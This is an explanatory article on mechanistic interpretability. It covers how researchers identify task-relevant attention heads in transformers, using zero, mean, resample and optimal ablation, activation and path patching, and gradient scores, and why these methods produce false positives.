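# Identifying task-relevant attention heads in transformers, and the false positives of pruning methods

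## Attention heads, task relevance and the kinds of error

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes in text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Two kinds of layer alternate inside it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information at each token position separately, while attention layers carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still a standard test subject, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in all. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines six models that have between 512 and 1,920 heads each.

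Some attention heads matter a great deal to some tasks, but most matter little to any given task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network, try to find the ones that matter. They can test a head directly by removing or altering its output and measuring how much worse the model gets. This is slow for a large model, so they use shortcuts such as gradients, scores borrowed from pruning (deleting parts of a network to make it smaller), learned switches on heads, and removing many heads at once. These shortcuts also pick out heads that the task does not need. Identifying those mistakes requires knowing what a head does and what it means for a task to need it.

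### What a head computes

At every token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) writes an attention layer's computation in a form that makes the separate heads easy to see.

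Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. A dot product then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

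Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The $A_{ij}$ are the attention weights, and a head "attends" from $i$ to $j$ when $A_{ij}$ is large. The head then averages the values using those weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and an output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the width of the residual stream. So queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what the head takes from there and how it writes it to the residual stream.

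Textbooks usually describe the last step differently: stack the $r$ vectors of all $H$ heads into one long vector and multiply by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the two descriptions are equivalent. Cut the big matrix into one block per head and the product falls apart into a sum:

$$\left[W_O^1, \ldots, W_O^H\right]\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h\, r^h$$

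Each head contributes its own term to the sum, and no term depends on another head in the same layer. Setting $r^h$ to zero therefore removes exactly one term, which is why it makes sense to speak of removing a single head. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, where several query heads share keys and values. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) writes out the sum for this case, which still has one term per query head.

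The outputs of attention heads add together within a layer, but later layers respond nonlinearly to the change in the residual stream when a head is removed. The damage from removing two heads together therefore need not equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The standard example in this field is indirect object identification (IOI), a task named by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary". They built a dataset of such prompts from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, which corresponds to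 odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it requires the right name to be the top prediction among all tokens and not just to beat the other name.

Wang and colleagues then worked backwards from the model's output to find the heads responsible. They mainly used path patching, which replaces a head's output along one chosen path with its output from a prompt with different names. They found a circuit, a set of components that reproduces most of the model's performance on the task, with 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

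| Class | Heads | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
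| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Supply the name if the name movers are missing |

In the example sentence, the circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before, and where. At the final "to", the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) read that signal and write it into the queries of the name movers. The name movers would otherwise attend to both names, but the signal makes them attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. The signal has two parts, the identity of the repeated name and its position. Wang and colleagues swapped the two parts separately and found that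 position has more than twice the effect of identity.

To test the circuit, they replaced every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with unrelated names, and the model kept 87% of its logit difference. But they left all the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task without those after the first. The circuit is also less sparse than the 1.1% in the paper's introduction suggests, since it includes 26 of the 144 heads, or 18%. The lower figure counts pairs of a head and a token position.

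### Relevant, specific, necessary, sufficient

A head is *task-relevant* if changing its output changes the model's performance on a stated task, under a stated intervention and a stated metric. Bair and colleagues use the simplest version, the accuracy lost when the head's output becomes zero:

$$\Delta_h T = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus \{h\})$$

Whether a head counts as relevant depends on the stated metric. Removing a head might halve the odds of "Mary" over "John" without changing accuracy, because "Mary" is still the more likely answer. A method that looks only for damage will also miss the negative name movers, which are relevant to IOI because removing them raises the logit difference.

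*Task-specific* is a stronger claim: removal harms the stated task much more than unrelated ones. Bair and colleagues define it by "substantial" loss on the one and "minimal" loss on the others, with no threshold, so specificity is a matter of degree and depends on the comparison tasks. Kadir and colleagues turn it into a number. In their experiments the model reads a record with a website's domain name and IP address and has to copy one of the two. The controls are a question about the site's category, a question about what "IP" stands for, and a sum. Selectivity is the effect on the target task minus the average effect on the controls:

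$$\mathrm{Sel}(h) = \Delta^{\text{target}}(h) - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\Delta^{\text{category}}(h) + \Delta^{\text{vocabulary}}(h) + \Delta^{\text{arithmetic}}(h)\right)$$

A head passes this step if the result is above zero. This threshold is lenient, since a head would pass even if removing it worsened performance by 1.0 on the target and by 0.9 on every control.

Heads are *necessary* for a task if performance drops without them and *sufficient* if performance holds up with little else. Heads can be necessary without being sufficient. When Bair and colleagues zeroed five heads in Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 60 percentage points, compared with one point on general benchmarks. But when they removed most heads and kept the task-specific ones, performance was poor. Wang and colleagues' circuit comes much closer to sufficiency,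 at least among heads.

Some papers also use "sufficient" in a weaker sense. Kadir and colleagues take a head's output from a prompt that asks for the IP address, insert it into a prompt that asks for something else, and check whether the IP address becomes more probable. If it does, the head counts towards sufficiency, even though the rest of the network runs as usual and the address may remain an unlikely answer.

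### Precision, recall and what counts as a positive

Researchers score a method by comparing the heads it selects with a reference set, the heads they treat as correct. Precision is the share of selected heads that are in the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the method selects.

In the pruning literature, a positive is a head that the method keeps, not one it removes. A false positive is a head that the method keeps even though it does not meet the criterion of relevance, and a false negative is a relevant head that the method removes. A false positive wastes a little memory if the goal is only a smaller model, but if someone treats the remaining heads as an explanation of the task, it leads them to a false conclusion about the model.

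In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested FLAP, a pruning method that scores heads by their weights and activations, on IOI in GPT-2 small. Their reference set was a 21-head circuit found by an automated form of path patching, rather than the 26 heads above. FLAP kept 49 heads with a recall of 80.95%, or 17 of the 21. The other 32 are false positives against this reference, so precision is only 35%. A random draw of 49 of the model's 144 heads would include about 7 of the 21.

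The paper's modified version of FLAP, which scores heads by how their activations differ between matched prompts, kept 22 heads, of which 16 were in the reference set. This raised precision to 73% and lost only one reference head. But the 22 heads restored only 67% of the model's logit difference, compared with 94% for the original 49. Some of FLAP's 32 "false" positives therefore probably do help with the task, and precision can only be as reliable as the reference set used to calculate it.

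### Three kinds of false positive

Three mistakes can make a pruning method select a head that is not in the reference set. The mismatch alone does not show which mistake occurred, and each needs a different test.

An **estimation error** occurs when a head's measured effect differs from its real effect. The approximation may be poor for that head, the sample may be too small, or the intervention may not do what it is supposed to do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports an example from existing code that was supposed to zero one head of GPT-2 small, but zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after $W_O$ had mixed the heads together. On a task of copying repeated words, the measured effects had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct removal, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. Because this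 was a bug and not an approximation, it is little evidence of how large the errors of gradient or pruning methods are, but it shows that a very wrong ranking can look normal. Correctly intervening on the same head exposes estimation errors.

**General heads.** A head can have a real effect on a task without being specific to it, because it serves many tasks. Bair and colleagues' search for task-specific heads sometimes returned "universal heads", mostly in the first two layers, which they had to filter out. Removing one of these, head 29 in layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, lowers accuracy by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. A search that looked only at mathematics would rank it very highly as a mathematics head. Huang's corrected experiment has a milder version of the problem. Its top five heads affected copying much more than random heads did, but the evidence that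 they mattered more to copying than to arithmetic was weak (p = 0.078) and got weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274).

Selecting a general-purpose head is an error only if the head is claimed to be specific to the task. The previous-token heads in the IOI circuit attend to the preceding token in any text, but IOI still needs them. Even the name movers are not obviously specific to IOI. Wang and colleagues found that most of them contribute to predictions on repeated strings of random tokens, which contain no grammatical objects to identify. A general head can therefore be a true positive for relevance and a false positive for specificity, so results are hard to score when a paper does not state which it is claiming.

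A **wrong-role head** matters to the task but does a different job from the one claimed for it. Induction heads are easy to mislabel in this way because they are known for continuing repeated patterns. After seeing A followed by B, they raise the score of B when A appears again. In IOI, however, Wang and colleagues found that the circuit uses their output as a pointer to the earlier position of "John". If removing induction head 5.5 hurts performance on IOI, that is evidence that the head matters, but not that the model solves the task by continuing patterns. Similarly, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that describes the S-inhibition heads as directly suppressing the subject's score at the end of the sentence. In Wang and colleagues' account, these heads affect the score indirectly, by changing where the name movers attend.

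Huang arranges causal claims on a ladder that fits these mistakes well: correlation, decodability (a simple classifier can read the information from the head), intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. The false claim is of an intervention effect for an estimation error, a specific causal contribution for a general head, and a mechanistic role for a wrong-role head. Removing a head and measuring the damage can establish an intervention effect but not a mechanistic role, however carefully it is done.

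### What the errors cost

Editing a model's behaviour is the most direct use of head identification. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe work by Basile and colleagues in which suppressing 32 heads cut toxic output by 34 to 51%, substantially more than suppressing random heads. An edit like this harms other abilities if the list includes a general head. Llama-3.1-8B answered a whole set of programming problems with the same function for checking whether a number is prime after head 29 of layer 1 was removed. If the list is full of estimation errors, the failure is harder to notice, because the edit may do little damage and leave the unwanted behaviour unchanged.

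Standard test scores can miss false positives in classifiers that monitor attention heads. Kadir and colleagues trained classifiers to read the outputs of selected heads and flag when a model is retrieving network information from its context. The classifiers used 20 heads that had passed the selectivity test above, and they separated held-out examples perfectly in all five models. But they also flagged every prompt that asked for an IP address when the context held no record containing one, so they were responding to the wording of the question. A further filter, which discarded heads that reacted to network vocabulary alone, fixed this in three Qwen models but had no effect in two Gemma models from Google. On a small set of more natural prompts, the filtered detectors caught all 25 positive cases but wrongly flagged 13 of the 25 negative ones, which is too many false alarms for practical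 monitoring.

When the goal is to explain a model, errors in identifying heads lead to wrong predictions about new inputs. According to Wang and colleagues, the model tells the two names apart by which one occurs twice, so repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" to the prompts, the model's preference for the wrong name rose from 0.7% of cases to 23.4%. Adding a sentence about "John" instead lowered it to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without the circuit, but a list of 26 important heads without their roles would not have suggested which prompts to try.

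## Removing or replacing the output of one head

The most direct way to find out whether a task depends on a head is to run the model with that head's output changed. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on prompt $x$, and let $M_h(x, a)$ be its output when a vector $a$ replaces whatever head $h$ would have produced. Everything before the head runs as usual, and everything after it recomputes with the new value. With a performance measure $P$, averaged over many prompts, the head's effect is

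$$\Delta_h = P\big(M(x)\big) - P\big(M_h(x, a)\big)$$

The methods below differ in their choice of $a$ and in which later components receive it. In the table, $N$ is the number of heads in the model, and a pass is one run of the model over the test prompts.

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Question it answers | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does performance drop if the head writes nothing? | $N+1$ |
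| Mean ablation | Its average over reference prompts | Does the output need to vary from prompt to prompt? | $N+1$, and one over the reference prompts |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a random other prompt | Does the output need to fit this prompt? | $N+2$ |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that does least damage | How well can the model do with no information from the head? | Many training steps per head |
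| Patching, corrupting | Its output on a matched, corrupted prompt | Does the behaviour need the original output? | $N+2$ |
| Patching, restoring | Its original output, put into the corrupted run | Is the original output enough to bring the behaviour back? | $N+2$ |
| Path patching | Its output on a matched prompt, along one route only | Which later component uses the output? | Up to $2N+2$ per receiving component |

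These computations are quick on GPT-2 small. Huang ran a complete analysis of its 144 heads, controls included, in 199 seconds on an Apple M5 processor without a graphics card, so there is little point in using the shortcuts on a model that size except to check them. Larger models have more heads, and each forward pass is slower. Long answers multiply the computation again because a model needs one forward pass for every token it generates. A mathematics solution of 10,000 tokens therefore takes 10,000 passes for each head and each problem.

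### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets $a = 0$. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a reference set of prompts $D$:

$$a = \mu_h = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\left[h(x')\right]$$

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, split a head's output into its average and a deviation that depends on the prompt, $h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$. Suppose a head writes almost the same vector on every prompt. The head carries almost no information about the prompt, but removing its output may still do a lot of damage because later layers can come to rely on that constant. Zero ablation will therefore rank the head highly, which is a false positive if the aim is to find the heads that pick out "Mary". Mean ablation will score it near zero.

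Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation on IOI, found the results noisy, and switched to mean ablation. They computed the means over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over IOI prompts would still contain whatever those prompts have in common, including the repeated name that the circuit detects. They also averaged within each sentence template, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another.

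An average can also leak information by accident. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate mean for each token position over 20,000 IOI prompts of varying length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there is that prompt's own activation, and the ablation removes nothing. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

Resample ablation sets $a = h(x')$ for a randomly drawn prompt $x'$, which avoids artificial vectors because the head actually produces this output on $x'$. But the output also carries information about $x'$, which creates another problem.

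### Damage from the replacement itself

Li and Janson distinguish two reasons why performance drops when a head's output is removed or replaced. The first is deletion, in which the model loses information that the head supplied. Only this is evidence that the task needs the head. The second, which they call spoofing, is that the replacement inserts false information. The replacement may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may be inconsistent with the rest of the network's activations and push later layers into states that never came up in training.

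They illustrate the difference with a classifier that relies entirely on one component to tell two inputs apart. Normally it gives the right label probability 1. Without the component's information, a classifier that responds sensibly should give each label probability 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. That information is equally absent if the component's output is taken from the other input, but the classifier then gives the wrong label probability 1, and the loss is infinite.

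Their answer, optimal ablation, replaces the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\ \|\ M_h(x, a)\big) \right]$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the altered model's predictions from the original ones. No other total removal gives a lower loss than optimal ablation, because any replacement that does not depend on the prompt is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and the average loss over the draws cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Zero, mean and resample ablation also do not depend on the prompt, so they delete exactly as much information as optimal ablation does, and any extra loss they cause must come from spoofing.

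Li and Janson applied six kinds of ablation to the 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In the table, "matched prompt" means the head's output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Average damage (KL) | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this (median component) | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
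| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, using a better constant than zero removes about nine tenths of the damage seen under zero ablation. The last column suggests that zero ablation also ranks components differently from the other methods. This matters for finding heads, whereas a uniform exaggeration of the damage would leave the ranking unchanged. However, the column measures agreement with another intervention, not with a known right answer. The matched prompt has its own spoofing problem, since it inserts names that are not in the sentence. This may be why its average damage is eight times that of optimal ablation, although the two are close for the median component. A few components, perhaps the ones that carry names,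 account for most of the gap.

Optimal ablation has another drawback besides the training it needs. It replaces the head's output with the constant that helps the model most, which may be one the head never produces. Li and Janson concede that their circuits may therefore use mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They also argue that optimal ablation is a fairer way to evaluate circuits. Under the other kinds of ablation, an automated search found circuits with fewer connections than Wang and colleagues' hand-built one and 84 to 85% less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size improved on the hand-built one by only 29%. This result supports optimal ablation if the hand-built circuit is assumed to be roughly right, so it cannot also be evidence that the circuit is right.

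Park and colleagues use zero ablation despite knowing these objections. They study heads that become active when a language model gets extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and they zero five to ten at a time. They want to know how benchmark scores change when a group of heads is completely off, and they do not claim to measure the heads' normal contribution. They also argue that a meaningful average is hard to construct for open-ended mathematics, where prompts differ in length, content and stage of the solution. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they mean-ablated two groups of five heads, one linked to reasoning and one to the model before reasoning training. Ablating either group lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from about 60 to about 50.

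The first argument is sound as long as the conclusion stays equally narrow. The pilot is weaker support, because the drops would also be equal if the two groups mattered equally. In the main experiment on that benchmark, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, while zeroing the older ones lowered it to 53.0, the opposite of the expected order. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score by 3.4 points, or about one problem. The largest effect came from zeroing a comparison group of heads taken from a circuit for trivia questions, which reduced the small model to 0% on all four benchmarks. These may be general heads that the model needs for everything, or the zeros may have pushed the model so far from its normal states that it stopped producing usable text. Zero ablation cannot distinguish these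 explanations, and mean-ablating that group would have been a useful check.

### Activation patching in two directions

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a matched prompt instead of a random one. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, describes the standard procedure. First, the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves its activations. Then it runs on "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". Finally, it runs on the Colosseum prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

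The pair of prompts determines what the test can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pair the Colosseum prompt with several others. An Italian translation locates the components that represent the language, and a prompt about the Louvre locates those that process the landmark. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates those that determine which fact the model retrieves. The test excludes any head with the same output on both prompts, because replacing its output changes nothing. Patching can therefore exclude some general heads that zero ablation would flag. Bair and colleagues, whose search was based on zeroing, had to filter out such "universal heads". But patching will still flag a previous-token head that carries a name forward if the name differs between the prompts.

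Researchers can patch in either direction. Call the original prompt clean and its partner corrupted. *Noising* puts a corrupted output into the clean run and checks whether the behaviour breaks. *Denoising* puts a clean output into the corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour returns. With the logit difference $LD$ as the measure, the usual score for denoising is

$$S_h = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

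A score of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it restored everything. For noising, the numerator becomes $LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{patched}}$.

Noising and denoising can select different heads. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a component C that depends on components A and B. If C needs both, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. Denoising therefore misses heads that work only in combination. If C needs only one of them, denoising A restores the behaviour, but noising A has no effect because B is intact. Noising therefore misses heads that have a substitute, including the backup name movers.

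A component can also get a high denoising score without being able to do the task alone. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that recognises the combination. The neuron cannot do the task without the head, but patching its clean output into a run on random words restores "Prize" completely, because that output already contains the result of everything that came before it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes the same distinction for larger models, noting that activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, which is not necessarily where the responsible weights are.

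Matched prompts are not always available, because the replacement happens position by position and the two prompts need the same number of tokens in the same roles. Li and Janson point out that even "Paris is a city" and "Paris is not a city" don't meet this requirement, because "not" shifts every later word by one position, so each receives the activation of a different word. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying reward models (which score a language model's answers during training), pairs the preferred and rejected answers to the same question and copies activations over the length they share. This avoids having to write matched prompts, but two answers rarely match word for word, so the replacements are probably closer to resample ablation than to a controlled swap.

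An older way to get a corrupted run is to add random noise to the model's encoding of the key words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this with swapping in a different word. On 500 IOI prompts, they corrupted the second "John", denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. When they measured the probability of the right name, they detected six of the 13 heads in the main classes with each method, but not the same six. With word swaps, they detected one of three name movers and three of four S-inhibition heads. With noise, they detected no name movers and two S-inhibition heads, and duplicate-token head 0.10 had a negative effect, although it helps with the task.

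Zhang and Nanda suggest that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. A word swap kept this pattern but reversed the names, while noise split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean outputs recovered the full logit difference after a word swap but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative but recommend word swaps, and PatchLens teaches the method with them.

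Every detected head was in Wang and colleagues' circuit, so the errors were almost entirely omissions. Many resulted from the choice of which word to corrupt. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", almost every variant found all three name movers. A head missing from one patching experiment may therefore just not respond to the difference between that experiment's prompts.

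### Path patching from the output backwards

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, by every route to the output. An early head may change the answer by writing to the final prediction, or by changing what a later head attends to. Path patching separates these routes. To measure the effect of head $h$ on a receiving component $R$, with a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the steps are:

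1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on $x$ again with $h$ set to its output on $x'$ and all other heads held at their outputs on $x$. Record what $R$ now receives.
3. Run it on $x$ once more, give $R$ the recorded input, and let everything after $R$ compute normally. The drop in performance is the effect of $h$ through $R$.

Holding the other heads fixed in the second step blocks every route that passes through another head. The MLP layers still recompute, so "direct" routes here can include MLPs. If $R$ is the final output, the third step is unnecessary.

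Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit by applying this method backwards from the output. With the output as $R$, patching any of the three name movers greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching either negative name mover greatly increased it. They then looked for what the name movers depend on. The name movers' values appeared simply to copy names, and the key for "Mary" probably contains little about the task because the name comes so early in the sentence, so they turned to the queries. With the name movers' queries as $R$, the four S-inhibition heads stood out.

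Path patching can detect when a head has been assigned the wrong role, which the other tests in this section cannot. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, GPT-5 described the S-inhibition heads as lowering the subject's score directly. Zeroing those heads or using ordinary patching would show a large effect whether or not that were true. Path patching can compare their direct effect on the output with their effect through the name movers' queries. It can also distinguish a component that works through a second one from a component whose direct signal the second one merely amplifies. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these two cases look identical in ordinary patching.

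The drawback is that there are many routes to test. Li and Janson count 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small if a head's query, key and value inputs are separate, and 28,512 of them run between two heads. Working backwards keeps the search manageable because only the heads found at one step become receivers at the next. But if one step misses a head, the search also misses the heads that act only through it.

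### Zeroing the right vector

All of these tests require the code to change only one head's output. The faulty code that Huang found zeroed a head-sized slice after the multiplication by $W_O$. Each head has its own slice before that multiplication, but afterward every channel can contain a contribution from every head.

A small example shows how badly this can go. Take a layer with two heads, each of which produces a single number, and a residual stream with two channels. Let the heads produce $r^1 = 2$ and $r^2 = 1$, and let

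$$W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 3 \\ 2 & -1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_O \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{head 1}} + \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{head 2}} = \begin{bmatrix} 5 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose the model's score on the task is the value in the second channel, so the intact model scores 3.

| Intervention | Layer output | Score | Drop |
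|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3) | 3 | |
| Zero head 1 before $W_O$ | (3, −1) | −1 | 4 |
| Zero channel 1 after $W_O$ | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| Zero head 2 before $W_O$ | (2, 4) | 4 | −1 |
| Zero channel 2 after $W_O$ | (5, 0) | 0 | 3 |

Head 1 supports the task and head 2 slightly hurts it, but the faulty version makes head 1 appear irrelevant and head 2 appear essential. Zeroing channel 1 removes 2 units that came from head 1 and 3 that came from head 2, but leaves the 4 units that head 1 wrote to the channel that matters for the task.

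This error caused the mismatched rankings in Huang's copying experiment on GPT-2 small (r = 0.057). DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, gave the same result (r = 0.001). The fix is to zero the head's slice of the input to $W_O$. Tests included with Huang's code confirm that only the requested slice changes and that the original output returns once the intervention is off. Li and Janson also intervene before $W_O$, but for a different reason. If they intervened after it, their optimised constant could write to directions of the residual stream that the head cannot reach.

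Even when applied in the right place, Huang's intervention is still zero ablation. After the correction, the top five heads for copying were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. None of these is among the four induction heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit, although the task suits induction heads. This may be because several induction heads do the same job, so removing one has little effect. Or it may be because zeroing heads in the first two layers, which feed all later layers, does damage that has little to do with copying. Huang names this second possibility as a limitation and did not run the mean or resample ablations that would test it.

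### What the measure can register

A correct intervention can appear to have no effect if the performance measure is too coarse. GPT-2 small scored 0.0% on addition, one of Huang's two tasks, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the other task, copying, it scored 99.5%, and an ablation could greatly reduce the probability of the right word without lowering accuracy, as long as that word remained the most probable.

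Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, $\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt})$, which averaged −0.83 on copying, a typical probability of about 44% for the right word. Removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. That would reduce 44% to about 29%, and the right word can easily still rank first at that probability. On addition the average was −7.44, a probability of roughly 1 in 1,700. Removing a head can still lower this number, but the model has no real ability to add, so the drop may only show that it has become less likely to answer with a number. An arithmetic control of this kind therefore gives limited evidence about whether a head is specific to copying.

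Accuracy can also mislead between the extremes. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that when several heads each add a little to the right answer's score, measuring accuracy may make it look as if only the head that happens to push the score past the threshold matters. Probability is continuous but can also distort a head's effect, because adding 2 to an answer's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

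Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted IOI prompts by swapping a name, the original answer's probability was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. A head needed an effect of about −0.027 to count as detected, and negative name mover 11.10 reached only −0.022. When they used three random names instead, the probability was 0.0005, and both negative name movers went undetected. Both heads were detected in each case with the logit difference, which has no lower limit. Zhang and Nanda recommend it for this reason and because it is unaffected by a head that raises the scores of all names equally. KL divergence, which Li and Janson use, also registers negative heads, but it counts every change in the predictions as damage, including changes unrelated to the task.

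The logit difference has a weakness that matters particularly for false positives. After a name swap, the corrupted run prefers the wrong name about as strongly as the clean run prefers the right one. Suppose the two runs have logit differences of 3.56 and −3.56, and a patch disrupts the model so thoroughly that it no longer prefers either name. The logit difference is then 0, and the restoration score is

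$$S_h = \frac{0 - (-3.56)}{3.56 - (-3.56)} = 0.5$$

A patch can appear to restore half of the behaviour when it has only destroyed the model's preference for the wrong name. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two names' scores separately, because a patch that restores the behaviour, unlike one that merely breaks the model, raises the score of the right name.

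## Gradient estimates of a head's effect

Exact tests need at least one run of the model for every head. A single backward pass, the calculation used in training to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all heads at once. A head's gradient is the rate at which a score changes as the head's output changes. Multiplying it by the planned change in output estimates the effect of that change. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the head's output. Otherwise, it can pick out heads that have no effect and miss heads that have a large one.

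### A mask on every head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. They scored a head by how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the model's error on an example, reacts to a slight change in the mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial h(x)}\right|$$

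The second form follows from the chain rule, because the masked head contributes $\xi_h h(x)$ to its layer. Switching the head off changes $\xi_h$ by −1. So $I_h$ is the absolute change in loss that a linear approximation predicts for zero ablation, averaged over examples.

In 2019 they tested the score on two models, removing the lowest-scoring heads first, 10% at a time. An English-French translation model with 288 heads could lose 20% without noticeable harm. BERT, a Google model with 144 heads that they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, could lose 40%. Beyond those points, performance fell sharply. The score also gave a better pruning order than removing each head separately and measuring the damage, which is surprising because the score only approximates the effect of removal. This may be because they measured the damage with accuracy and BLEU, a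 translation score based on word overlap, which are both coarse measures. Only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in the translation model's encoder changed BLEU significantly when removed, and four of those eight removals improved it.

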